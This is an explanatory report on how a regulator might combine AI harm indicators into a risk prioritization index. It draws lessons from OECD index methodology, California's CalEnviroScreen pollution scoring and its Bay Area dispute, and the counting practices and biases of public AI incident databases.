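# Combining AI harm indicators into one risk prioritization index

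## What a risk prioritization index is and how a regulator would use one

A risk prioritization index is a single number, made from several different measurements, that helps an authority decide what to examine first. The technique comes from official statistics, where governments and international bodies use it to compare countries on subjects such as competitiveness or sustainability. A 2006 review cited more than 160 of these indexes. An index of AI harm would combine recorded incidents, results of tests of what a model can do, the number of people a system reaches, and how badly those people could be hurt. The regulator would then sort AI systems by the result and start at the top.

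Regulators want such a list because they cannot look at everything. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), also coordinates the oversight of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands. It received over 13,500 complaints and tips about possible privacy breaches in 2025, 75 percent more than the year before, according to Monterie (2026), in *Klachtenregen bij Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. Not all of these complaints concern AI, but they all take up the AP's time. Its budget will fall by €3.1 million to €56.8 million in 2027, as Monterie (2026) reported in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. France's data regulator, the CNIL, now supervises under the EU's AI Act and has made high-risk AI a priority for 2026, while citing "limited resources relative to its growing workload", according to MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in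 annual report* (2026).

An authority in this position picks a sector and takes a sample. Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) summarises what the AP learned from a sample of debt collection agencies, which it published in October 2026. The agencies use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt, and to search registers and the internet for a debtor's contact details, bank details or social media activity. The AP saw risks of wrong decisions and discrimination. An authority may have good reasons for choosing debt collectors over landlords or insurers, and an index is one way to put those reasons into figures that outsiders can check and dispute.

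### Indicators and the parts of a risk

The standard manual for building an index is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the OECD with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The handbook defines an indicator as a measure derived from observed facts that can show where something stands relative to others. A composite indicator, or index, combines several indicators into one number using an underlying model, which is an explicit idea of what the number represents and how each indicator contributes to it.

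Gross domestic product has a good underlying model, which uses prices to add up things with no common physical unit, such as cars and haircuts. AI harms have no market prices, so whoever builds the index has to decide, for example, how many wrongly rejected job applicants weigh as much as one patient whom a triage program sent home with a heart attack. The OECD acknowledges that indexes in fields without an established theory can be very subjective, and asks builders to be open about their choices.

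Mazziotta (2024), in *The perfect composite index does not exist*, sets out the formal version of an index for Italy's statistics institute. The builder starts with a table X of n rows and m columns, where each row is a thing to rank and each column is an indicator, so x<sub>ij</sub> is the value of indicator j for thing i. The index replaces the table with a single column S, where s<sub>i</sub> is the score of thing i, and all the builder's decisions are about how to get from X to S.

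In a risk index, the columns usually stand for hazard, exposure, vulnerability and severity. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a chatbot's tendency to agree with a suicidal user or a model's ability to find holes in a bank's software. Exposure is how many people, or how much activity, the system reaches. Vulnerability is how badly those people would be hurt if something went wrong. For example, a wrong answer about medication might be a nuisance to a pharmacist but a disaster for a frightened sixteen-year-old. Severity is how bad a harm is, usually graded on a scale from minor to fatal. It is easy to confuse with vulnerability, which describes the people before any harm has happened.

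These quantities can also be correlated. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, observes in its sixth report on AI, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), that children and young people increasingly turn to AI for emotional advice and company. Those in vulnerable positions use it relatively more and are less able to judge the risks. A plain count of users would not show that the people the product could hurt most make up a larger share of its users than of the population.

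Four AI uses with made-up figures give these ideas something to work on.

**Invented example: four AI uses over one year (all figures are fictional)**

| AI use | Incidents recorded | Capability score (0–100) | People exposed (millions) | Vulnerability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 400 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Hiring software | 40 | 30 | 50 | 3 |
| Coding agents | 20 | 90 | 10 | 2 |
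| Medical triage | 10 | 60 | 30 | 4 |

An incident here is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure led to harm. The capability score represents a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. Vulnerability is a judgement on an ordinal scale, so 4 is worse than 3, but nobody has established by how much.

No row comes first in every column. Companion chatbots have the most incidents and the most vulnerable users, coding agents have the highest capability score, and hiring software reaches the most people. Medical triage is second for both capability and vulnerability, so a cautious inspector might well want to see it early even though it doesn't come first in any column. The table also has no column for severity, so a leaked conversation and a death each count as one of the chatbots' 400 incidents.

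### Choosing what to rank

The rows of this table are uses of AI, but an index can score other things, and the builder has to choose which before collecting any data. Published scores differ in this choice. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades companies. Concordia AI, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, computes a risk index for individual models from 15 developers. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring method, gives a number between 0 and 1 to each of 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, meaning kinds of failure in the technology and its handling.

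Each choice makes some data easy to use and other data nearly useless:

- **Models.** Capability tests fit perfectly, since a tester runs them on a model. Incident records fit badly. One model can sit underneath a companion chatbot, a hiring tool and a coding agent, and a news story about a harm may name the product without naming the model.
- **Companies.** The regulator gets an addressee, someone to write to and inspect, and can add evidence about a firm's safety practices. Large firms will tend to collect more incidents simply because they are large. The OECD's advice for countries is to divide by a suitable measure of size, such as population; for a firm that might be the number of users.
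- **Harm types.** Incident records sort fairly naturally into, say, voice-clone fraud and wrongful refusal of benefits. Exposure becomes vague, because nearly everyone with a telephone is exposed to voice-clone fraud. Someone must also translate the ranking into a list of organisations before an inspector can act on it.
- **Sectors or uses.** Exposure and vulnerability are easiest to estimate here, and existing inspectorates already divide their work this way. The capability column then needs a rule of its own: does hiring software get the score of the best model on the market, or of the model that most vendors really use?

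The index also depends on how broadly each row is defined. The AP describes AI at many points in recruitment, from video interviews by virtual recruiters to game-based tests that filter candidates. If the index's builder gave each of these its own row, the incidents and users of "hiring software" would be spread over several rows, and each row would look smaller than the original even though the software and its harms had not changed.

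A builder also needs a list of the AI systems to be ranked. The AP has only a limited public overview of the AI systems on sale for recruitment and of who uses them. Organisations often mislabel AI systems as algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). This could keep a system off the list altogether. Country rankings never had this problem. An unregistered system gets no score, which in practice has much the same effect as a score of zero.

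### Three uses with different demands

A regulator can publish a score to draw attention and prompt debate among journalists and legislators. The OECD mainly has this use in mind when it says composite indicators "must be seen as a means of initiating discussion and stimulating public ...". An error in a score used this way causes some embarrassment and requires a correction.

The index must be more accurate when a regulator uses it to order inspections, because an error can send inspectors to a harmless product for weeks while a harmful one stays in use. Each inspection produces better information than the score contained, and the regulator can use it to correct the index. The regulator can also inspect a few randomly chosen low-ranked systems to learn what the index overlooks. The score needs to be right about broad groups, but whether a system ranks fourth or sixth hardly matters if inspectors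 will reach both soon.

The most demanding use of an index is to trigger legal duties or funding, because this requires a cutoff score above which a unit receives priority. Two systems with almost the same score can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff and be treated entirely differently. Their owners then have a strong incentive to dispute the indicators behind the score, or to improve the score without reducing the risk. Despite this difficulty, California gives each neighbourhood a pollution score and uses it to direct public money.

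Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, duties depend on which category an AI practice or system falls into: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, or the rest. For most businesses, the practical question is whether a system is high-risk. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines to help them answer it, as Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

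The categories still involve something close to a ranking. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the Act's lists, explains how a new use can join the high-risk list. The use must fall within one of eight areas and pose a risk equivalent to or greater than that of the uses already listed. The Commission has to consider severity and probability, along with factors including the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data it processes, and the current and potential extent of harm. An index could be built from these factors, but the law attaches no numbers to them and leaves the Commission a margin of discretion.

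The Commission applied this method to AI cameras that detect traffic offences or track crowd density. It had found incidents involving these cameras but decided that they did not match the risk of the police systems on the list, mainly because traffic offences are typically administrative and carry less intrusive consequences than crimes, while crowd monitoring has no direct effect on fundamental rights. Readers can dispute this reasoning more easily than a score of 0.43. Comparing one candidate with a list is manageable, but ranking thirty this way would be slow and probably inconsistent.

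### The ten building steps

For those who do want a number, the OECD and JRC lay out a sequence of ten steps:

1. Theoretical framework: define what the index is to measure.
2. Data selection: choose indicators that are sound, relevant and available for all units.
3. Missing data: estimate the gaps, and record how reliable each estimate is.
4. Multivariate analysis: see which indicators move together.
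5. Normalisation: convert the indicators to a common scale.
6. Weighting and aggregation: decide how much each counts and how they combine.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: rebuild the index with other defensible choices and see what moves.
8. Back to the data: trace each score to the indicators that drive it.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the result with existing measures.
10. Visualisation: present it clearly and accurately.

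The steps depend on one another, and a mistake in the first does the most damage. The OECD warns that a badly defined concept is likely to be badly measured, and that the framework should start from what is desirable to measure instead of whatever data exist. It also cautions against mixing inputs with outputs, as when an innovation index adds research spending to the number of new products. The invented table similarly mixes incidents, which are harm that has already happened, with capability, exposure and vulnerability, which are conditions for harm that might happen. A regulator who wants to know where people are being hurt now and one who wants to know where the next disaster could come from should probably use different columns, or at least weight them differently.

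The OECD wrote this guidance for ranking countries, and some of it transfers poorly to AI. The techniques in step 4 need many more rows than columns, and their results have no known statistical properties when the sample is small, so they can't be used on a table of four AI uses. Step 3 is harder still, because standard methods for filling gaps assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Companies have a motive not to report embarrassing incidents, which violates that assumption, and the OECD notes that no statistical test can detect when this is happening.

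### Whether any AI regulator publishes such an index

As of December 2026, no AI regulator appears to publish a composite index that ranks AI systems, uses or companies by risk. The existing scores for models, companies and failure types come from nonprofits and researchers. Two public bodies come close to doing so, in different ways.

The Commission's review comes closest in the evidence it uses. It sorted 3,791 incidents into six legal categories. These were all the incidents that the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, an automated collection built mostly on media coverage, had gathered between January 2024 and the end of May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU law, and about 30 percent deserved a closer look. Beyond that, the Commission used phrases such as "substantial part" because the database's summaries were too short to support precise proportions. It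 ended with an unranked watch list that includes AI companions, debt collection software and political disinformation. Records that cannot support precise percentages would not support a score to two decimals, though they might support a coarse ranking.

The AP's publication is the closest in form to a risk prioritization index. Twice a year it publishes a colour-coded table of nine "pillars", including standards, registration and the visibility of incidents, and gives each one of four ratings from "on course" to "insufficient progress". In the winter 2025/2026 edition four pillars had the worst rating, up from two in the summer edition. One was the visibility of incidents, which the AP says often stay hidden. The table has no overall score, and it cannot direct an inspector to a particular system because it rates how well the Netherlands as a whole controls AI.

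It is reasonable to publish indicators without combining them into a total. The OECD describes a long disagreement between aggregators, who think a bottom line captures something real and wins the attention of policy makers, and non-aggregators, who would stop at a good set of indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. A dashboard like the AP's keeps good results in some columns from hiding a bad result in another. Mazziotta replies that the human eye cannot take in more than three dimensions. Regulators have a more practical reason to combine indicators. Inspectors visit one company before another, so somebody ends up weighing incidents against exposure with or without a formula. Without a formula, staff do this weighing in a planning meeting, where they can respond to details the dashboard omits, but outsiders are unlikely to see how much each factor counted.

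## How California scores pollution burden and vulnerability

Since 2013, California has published CalEnviroScreen, an index that ranks neighbourhoods by how much pollution they face and how vulnerable their residents are to it. The state has used the results to direct public money since 2014. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), a scientific office within the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), builds the index and released version 5.0 on July 1, 2026. An AI regulator could borrow much of the design, because it would also have to consider both a hazard and the vulnerability of the people exposed to it. It could also learn from more than a decade of public complaints about the results.

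A standard risk assessment often estimates the harm from one pollutant or one source at a time. In the technical report *CalEnviroScreen 5.0*, August, Bangia and colleagues (2026) explain that people meet many pollutants at once, and that poverty and illness make the same pollution more harmful. CalEPA calls the combined result cumulative impacts. Its 2005 definition includes sensitive populations and socioeconomic factors "to the extent data are available". This condition shapes the whole index, since OEHHA uses only datasets that cover the entire state. The score leaves out indoor air quality, for example. Benjamin Huynh, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told CalMatters (2026) that San Francisco has data on it but California as a whole does not.

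### The 23 indicators

California's table has a row for each of 9,106 census tracts, areas that the US Census Bureau draws to hold roughly 2,500 to 8,000 residents each. Its columns are 23 indicators in four groups, which OEHHA calls components. Two components make up the pollution half of the score and two make up the population half.

| Component | Indicators | Weight of each indicator within its half |
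|---|---|---|
| Exposures (pollution) | Ozone, fine particles, children's lead risk from housing, diesel particles, drinking water contaminants, pesticide use, toxic releases from facilities, traffic | 8.3% |
| Environmental effects (pollution) | Cleanup sites, groundwater threats, hazardous waste, impaired waters, small air toxic sites, solid waste sites | 5.6% |
| Sensitive populations (population) | Asthma, cardiovascular disease, diabetes, low birth weight | 12.5% |
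| Socioeconomic factors (population) | Educational attainment, housing burden, linguistic isolation, poverty, unemployment | 10% |

OEHHA's exposure indicators use pollution sources, releases and concentrations as stand-ins for exposure, because no statewide data record what each neighbourhood's residents breathe in or swallow. Environmental effects indicators are even less direct. A landfill or a contaminated cleanup site shows that pollutants are present in a community, but not that anyone has come into contact with them, so OEHHA gives this component half the weight of exposures.

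The percentages in the last column follow from the formula rather than being chosen individually. OEHHA averages the indicators inside each component, so an indicator in a small component counts for more. For example, OEHHA averages asthma with three other indicators but ozone with seven. Version 5.0 added diabetes to the sensitive populations component, which lowered the weights of asthma, heart disease and low birth weight from a sixth of the population half of the score to an eighth each. August and colleagues describe the overall model as unchanged, and the formula is the same, but adding an indicator changes the weights of the others in its component.

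### From measurements to a score out of 100

OEHHA first replaces each measurement with its percentile, meaning the percentage of tracts with a lower value. Its published example is a tract in Parlier, a town southeast of Fresno, which is at the 95th percentile for pesticide use, with 3,052 pounds per square mile, but only the 15th for traffic.

Zeros and missing data need separate rules. A tract with no hazardous waste sites scores zero for hazardous waste, and OEHHA excludes it when ranking the tracts that have such sites. A tract with missing data for an indicator gets no score for it. The Parlier tract has a zero for impaired waters, which lowers its environmental effects average to 41. If OEHHA had treated that zero as missing data and averaged the other five indicators, the average would have been 49 and the tract's final score about 63 instead of 60. This distinction is hard to draw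 from AI incident records, because a product with no recorded incidents may be harmless or may be unmonitored.

An invented tract shows the remaining steps:

1. Its exposure percentiles average 70 and its environmental effects 40. With effects at half weight, pollution burden is (70 + 0.5 × 40) ÷ 1.5 = 60.
2. Its sensitive population percentiles average 50 and its socioeconomic factors 90. The population figure is (50 + 90) ÷ 2 = 70.
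3. OEHHA divides each figure by the highest one in the state and multiplies by 10. If the highest pollution burden is 80 and the highest population figure is 87.5, the tract gets 7.5 and 8.
4. The score is 7.5 × 8 = 60 out of a possible 100.

In general form, with E for exposures, F for environmental effects, S for sensitive populations and C for socioeconomic factors:

Score = [10 × (E + 0.5F) ÷ 1.5 ÷ P<sub>max</sub>] × [10 × (S + C) ÷ 2 ÷ V<sub>max</sub>]

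P<sub>max</sub> and V<sub>max</sub> are the highest pollution and population figures of any tract in the state, which in version 5.0 are 82.39 and 96.71.

A score of 60 is very high. The Parlier tract gets 6.88 for pollution and 8.78 for population, which multiply to 60.41 and put it in the top 5 percent of California tracts. Only a tract with both the worst pollution and the most vulnerable population in the state could score 100. Finally, OEHHA converts the scores to percentiles again, and the state allocates money by these ranks.

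The weights in the table affect how much each indicator changes the score. If the invented tract's diabetes percentile rose by 40 points, its score would go from 60 to 64.3. A 40-point rise in the ozone percentile would bring it to 63.3, and one in the solid waste sites percentile would bring it to 62.2.

The scaling in step 3 makes both halves run up to 10, which is easier to read, but it has no effect on the ranking. Every tract's score contains the same two divisors, so removing them would leave the tracts in the same order. August and colleagues write that the scaling ensures that the two halves contribute equally. But in a product, the half that varies more between tracts, relative to its size, has more influence on the order, and dividing by a maximum doesn't change that relative variation.

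### Why percentiles, and why multiplication

OEHHA uses percentiles partly because most people can understand them and the same method works for every indicator, however its values are distributed. The agency also doubts that its data are good enough to preserve the distances between tracts, which would require confidence in both the raw figures and the differences between them. August and colleagues caution that a tract at the 30th percentile is not necessarily three times as affected as one at the 10th.

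Their last reason is that OEHHA wants the index to find tracts that are badly off on many indicators, and a method that kept magnitudes could raise the score of a tract with one or two extreme values. Percentiles prevent this. If pesticide use in the Parlier tract rose tenfold, its percentile could climb only from 95 to 100, and its overall score would rise by less than half a point. That may be reasonable for a measure of accumulated burdens, but a regulator worried about an AI system that is unremarkable except for one potentially catastrophic capability would want that capability to have a large effect on the score.

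August and colleagues also give three reasons for multiplying the halves instead of adding them. Studies have found that poverty and stress amplify the damage pollution does. Among postmenopausal women, for example, the association between long-term exposure to fine particles and cardiovascular disease was 50 percent stronger in poorer neighbourhoods than in better-off ones. Risk assessors already use multipliers because some people, such as children, may be ten times more sensitive than others to some chemicals. Emergency planners have long scored risk as threat times vulnerability, which gives a wider range of scores than a sum.

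The medical evidence supports the idea that vulnerability multiplies the effect of a dose. It gives less support to multiplying these scores, which are averages of percentiles. OEHHA starts with percentiles because it does not trust the magnitudes, but multiplying the scores assumes that 8 is twice as much as 4. The wider range of scores that multiplication produces matters little, because OEHHA turns them back into ranks.

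Multiplying the scores instead of adding them changes the order of the tracts, however. Suppose one tract scores 9.5 for pollution and 2 for population, as a wealthy district beside a port might, and another scores 5 for both. The first tract ranks higher if the scores are added (11.5 to 10), but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied (25 to 19). With multiplication, a tract needs fairly high scores for both to reach the top of the list, which suits an index meant to find places where pollution and disadvantage coincide. Federal screening tools have combined similar data in other ways.

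### The cutoff and the money

Under its Cap-and-Invest system, California caps about 80 percent of its greenhouse gas emissions and sells emission permits at quarterly auctions. The state's share of the proceeds goes into a fund for climate projects. A 2016 law requires at least 25 percent of that fund to go to "disadvantaged communities". Another 5 percent is for low-income communities and households, and a further 5 percent is for those within half a mile of a disadvantaged community.

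CalEPA's *California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities* (2026) credits the index with helping to direct $9.2 billion of $12.8 billion in climate investments. The $9.2 billion includes money for low-income communities and households, which qualify by income regardless of their CalEnviroScreen score. Disadvantaged communities have received at least $7.2 billion since 2015, according to CalMatters.

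State law requires CalEPA to identify disadvantaged communities using geographic, socioeconomic, public health and environmental criteria, but it sets no cutoff. CalEPA has used the top quarter of scores since 2014. CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026) defends this cutoff partly by comparing it with other measures of hardship. In 2023, 34.8 percent of Californians were poor or near poor, about 22 percent of households had trouble affording food, and 15.3 percent of people aged 25 and over had no high school diploma. Some of these figures are above 25 percent and others below, so they don't support that cutoff in particular. CalEPA's other two reasons are more convincing. A much wider cutoff would spread the money too thinly to help, and keeping the old one gives continuity.

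The 2026 designation has four categories:

- **Top quarter by overall score.** This takes in 2,259 tracts.
- **Top 5 percent by pollution alone.** CalEPA applies this only to the 73 tracts that have no overall score because their population data are missing or unreliable. Some of these contain ports, airports or heavy industry, and nine qualify.
- **Carried over from 2022.** A tract qualifies if at least 25 percent of it overlaps with one that qualified in 2022 on its version 4.0 scores. This adds 436 tracts.
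- **Tribal lands.** Federally recognised tribes do not have to report much of the data behind the index to the state, so CalEPA designates their lands without requiring a score.

The last three categories correct for weaknesses in the ranking. Two deal with missing data by setting aside the overall score, which an AI regulator could also do for companies that have no duty to report incidents. The third, the carry-over rule, deals with instability, since about 20 percent of the top-quarter tracts changed between versions 4.0 and 5.0 even though the formula stayed the same. The rule protects a tract for one update only. The 2022 designation also kept every tract from 2017 regardless of its new score, so a tract that qualified in 2022 only for that reason cannot be carried over again.

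With the carry-overs, the numbered categories contain 2,704 tracts, just under 30 percent of the state. Their shared guaranteed minimum is still 25 percent of the fund. The first category will always contain a quarter of the scored tracts, however clean or dirty California becomes, so a tract can enter it only if another drops out.

Other bodies besides CalEPA also rely on the scores. For example, the Bay Area Air District runs a grant program that gave preference to projects in certain communities, including those in the top 30 percent. August and colleagues consider the index suitable for sharing out money across the state and for prioritising enforcement or cleanup. They advise against using it to study differences within a tract, follow trends between versions, or predict the effects of a proposed project. OEHHA cannot enforce this advice, and it admits in *Responses to Major Comments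 on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* that it cannot track every use of the tool.

### The Bay Area dispute

OEHHA released a draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0 in January 2026, and the San Francisco Bay Area objected more than anywhere else. More than 100 local groups sent the state three letters arguing that the Mission, South of Market and most of Chinatown should qualify, according to Local News Matters' *Bay Area groups push back on California map that determines disadvantaged communities* (2026). But in the City and County of San Francisco's *Comments on CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026), two city departments welcomed the fact that at least one Chinatown tract and additional Tenderloin tracts now ranked in the top quarter.

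Six tracts in Chinatown and the Tenderloin were in the draft's top quarter but dropped out of it in the final version in July. Brightline Defense (2026), a San Francisco advocacy organisation, counted 17 such tracts across the Bay Area. In Inside Climate News' *State Vulnerability Metric Overlooks San Francisco Neighborhoods*, a tenant with mice and mould in her home, whose tract was about to lose its status, said conditions in her neighbourhood had not improved.

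State officials told CalMatters that scores across California shifted slightly after the draft because they had added newer data and made corrections. Some corrections resulted from a complaint from Bayview-Hunters Point, a historically industrial part of San Francisco with a contaminated former naval shipyard. Residents could not understand why one tract's score had fallen so far since version 4.0. OEHHA found that the draft had left out some diesel sources, including the construction and mining equipment that had dominated the tract's diesel emissions in version 4.0. The draft had also excluded a large hazardous waste generator because of a wrong address.

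OEHHA corrected the diesel and hazardous waste data statewide, and made further corrections to the data on fine particles and cleanup sites after other comments. This may help explain how six tracts dropped out with no real change in local conditions. When a correction raises the figures for other tracts, a tract whose own figure is unchanged falls in percentile, and can end up below the cutoff if it was just above it. A spokesperson said the corrections only slightly changed the region's share of top-quarter tracts, which is compatible with Brightline's count.

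The errors were only part of the reason for the fall in Hunters Point. The tract's population has doubled since version 4.0, within the same boundary, and OEHHA thinks wealthier people have probably moved into new housing there. Because the index multiplies pollution by vulnerability, new neighbours who cut the invented tract's vulnerability figure from 8 to 4 would halve its score from 60 to 30, even though the air, the water and the original residents had not changed. OEHHA acknowledges that gentrification does not mean longer-term residents are any better off. Similarly, if a companion chatbot gained millions of untroubled adult users, its users' average vulnerability would fall, but the lonely teenagers already using it would be in just as much danger.

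Between versions 4.0 and 5.0, only 183 tracts, about 2 percent of the state's total, moved by more than 30 percentile points, and 38 of these had been above the 75th percentile. OEHHA attributes most of the drops among those 38 to new boundaries after the 2020 census, which often split one large tract into several smaller ones. The agency has added a warning to the online map for tracts with sharp changes, advising users to look at local data as well.

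OEHHA's main reply to the Bay Area is that scores are relative to other tracts in California, so a neighbourhood with serious pollution can still score low if others are worse off. A relative measure is the right kind for dividing a fixed sum of money. But the reply does not address the complaint that the ranking itself is wrong, either because the indicators miss problems such as bad indoor air or because a tract's average hides its poorest residents. Malcolm Yeung, who heads the Chinatown Community Development Center, told CalMatters that the new version puts dense urban areas in the Bay Area at a disadvantage. Density alone is unlikely to be the cause, since southeast Los Angeles and parts of Long Beach are also crowded and still rank in the top quarter.

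Huynh raises a more basic objection, telling CalMatters that composite indicators are exploratory tools and that nobody is supposed to make decisions with them. August and colleagues concede that their methods make the index sensitive to which indicators they use and how they combine them, as a Stanford-led audit of an earlier version also found, but they defend the simple methods as transparent and easy to reproduce. CalEPA also has to name disadvantaged communities by some method. Huynh's objection is strongest for tracts near the cutoff, while a place like Parlier would probably be on the list under almost any reasonable formula.

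Brightline asked CalEPA to widen the designation to the top 35 percent, to tracts within half a mile of a top-quarter tract, and to tracts that had been in the top quarter of version 3.0. Becker and Wicks (2026), who lead the Bay Area's legislative caucus, also asked for more ways to qualify. CalEPA finalized the designation in September 2026 without these additions. CalEPA's *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026* (2026) lists the same four categories as the July proposal, and OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities* gives the same counts. The tracts that missed out can still receive climate money if they qualify as low-income communities, but they have no claim on the 25 percent. OEHHA said changing the model's weights or structure was not feasible for version 5.0. It will consider such changes for version 6.0, on which work begins in 2027.

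## AI incident records as an indicator

Most AI incident records refer to something that happened or nearly happened, so they can seem like the most solid indicator in a risk index. In the invented table, companion chatbots have 400 incidents and medical triage has 10, but counts like these also depend on who reports an event, who decides that it qualifies, and how many events go into one record. Public collections differ so much in these practices that one counts a few hundred incidents a year and another several thousand.

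### How an event becomes a count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive that accepts submissions from anyone. It asks people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies, and editors then decide. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They need at least one source that supports the essential facts, but they do not judge whether every allegation is true.

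A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. An event can enter the database if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors also leave out failed benchmark tests, theoretical attacks and routine outages, even ones that thousands of users complain about.

Each article or court filing is a "report", and editors attach all reports about the same event to one incident record. A later lawsuit or recall does not start a new record. A slide presentation by the AI Incident Database counted 6,173 reports, several times the number of incidents. This rule keeps a widely covered crash from being counted fifty times, but editors still have to decide how much one record should cover. At the peak, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about 6,700 sexualised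 images of people per hour without their consent, and the whole episode is one record. At least 15 of the 148 records that editors added from May to July 2026 concern suspected AI fakes in Kosovo. Counting records would therefore make the Kosovo fakes look like the bigger problem.

*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD builds its monitor from news articles rather than submissions. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models from OpenAI sort the roughly 1,000 events that mention AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and about ten a day enter the monitor. An incident involves actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar older ones to determine whether to merge them.

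The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A long scandal can therefore be counted several times. Duplicates can also appear within those four days. On December 4, 2026, the monitor had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which investors' fears about AI and cryptography had set off.

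Both Bitcoin entries are hazards. So are five of the first eight entries for December 5, including a warning about AI from the head of MI6 and another from an investor in the AI company Anthropic. The monitor's total was then about 19,660, roughly twelve times the AIID's, but it includes warnings like these, so it is not a count of harms. The entries for actual harm also vary widely in size. A South Korean student who cheated in an exam is one incident, and so is AI-enabled fraud in Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. AIID editors would probably not record the Brazilian fraud as an incident, because their guide classes aggregate claims without identifiable events as "issues".

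The MIT AI Incident Tracker runs a language model over the AIID's reports to classify each incident and rate its severity. It adds no events of its own, so an index that used both collections would count the same events twice. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository has a wider scope. A product can enter it because people object to it, before anyone shows that it caused harm. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses AIAAIC records to rank harms.

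### What the growth in incidents means

The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). That is a rise of 55 percent. The OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reported. Neither number shows how much more dangerous AI became. A count of recorded incidents is roughly a product of three quantities:

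R = U × h × p

Here R is the number of recorded incidents, U is how much people use AI, h is the number of harmful events per use, and p is the share of harmful events that end up in the records. R can rise because U, h or p rises. If AI use doubled in 2025 and p stayed the same, a 55 percent rise in recorded incidents would mean that harm per use fell by 22 percent. If use grew by only 20 percent, the same rise would mean that harm per use increased by 29 percent.

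Use has grown, with generative AI reaching 53 percent of the population within three years, according to Stanford figures that ComplexDiscovery reported. The share p is harder to estimate and can change with one editor's interests. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports about election fakes in Kosovo prompted him to search the local press and work backwards through older stories. He warns readers not to treat the resulting cluster of records as a measure of how often harm occurred there.

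Those searches also affect the growth figures. Atherton's (2025) *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new records for August to October 2025. The January roundup listed 108, the April roundup 109 and the July one 148, which brought the numbering to 1618. Without the Kosovo records, the increase from April to July would be about 22 percent instead of 36. Many of the new records describe older events, including one from 2020. Totals for past years therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. The 2025 figure of 362 will probably rise.

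To adjust for press coverage, the OECD also reports incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news events. That share has fallen even though the number of incidents and hazards has grown, which suggests that part of the growth comes from journalists writing more about AI. The share is weak evidence about safety, because a year with many product launches would lower it without preventing any injuries.

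### Incidents per user

A regulator needs the number of incidents per user or per use to judge how dangerous a product is. Aviation has had such a figure for decades. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, and the figure is reliable because airlines count their passengers and fatal crashes rarely go unrecorded.

The invented example shows how much the division matters:

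| AI use | Incidents | People exposed (millions) | Incidents per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| Hiring software | 40 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Coding agents | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Medical triage | 10 | 30 | 0.3 |

Hiring software has twice as many incidents as coding agents, but less than half as many per person exposed. The regulator has to be careful when using both the count and the rate, because multiplying incidents per person by the number of people exposed gives the raw count again. The rate is useful for finding products that are unusually dangerous to each user, and the count for finding where the most recorded harm is.

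Dividing by users removes U from the formula but leaves p, which differs between products. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to overrepresent prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations. A teenager's death after months of chatbot conversations makes the news, while an applicant whom software rejects unfairly may never learn that software was involved. The AIID has one record for the allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants for employers, regardless of how many applicants were affected. The guide advises researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of these biases.

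Few rates of AI harm are public, though companies know how many people use their products and sometimes publish a rate. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found severe potential for "disempowerment", meaning damage to users' own judgement and agency, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Both figures have a proper denominator, but they measure signs of risk rather than actual harm. The two companies also define those signs differently, so their figures can't go in the same column of an index.

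### Severity scales and who applies them

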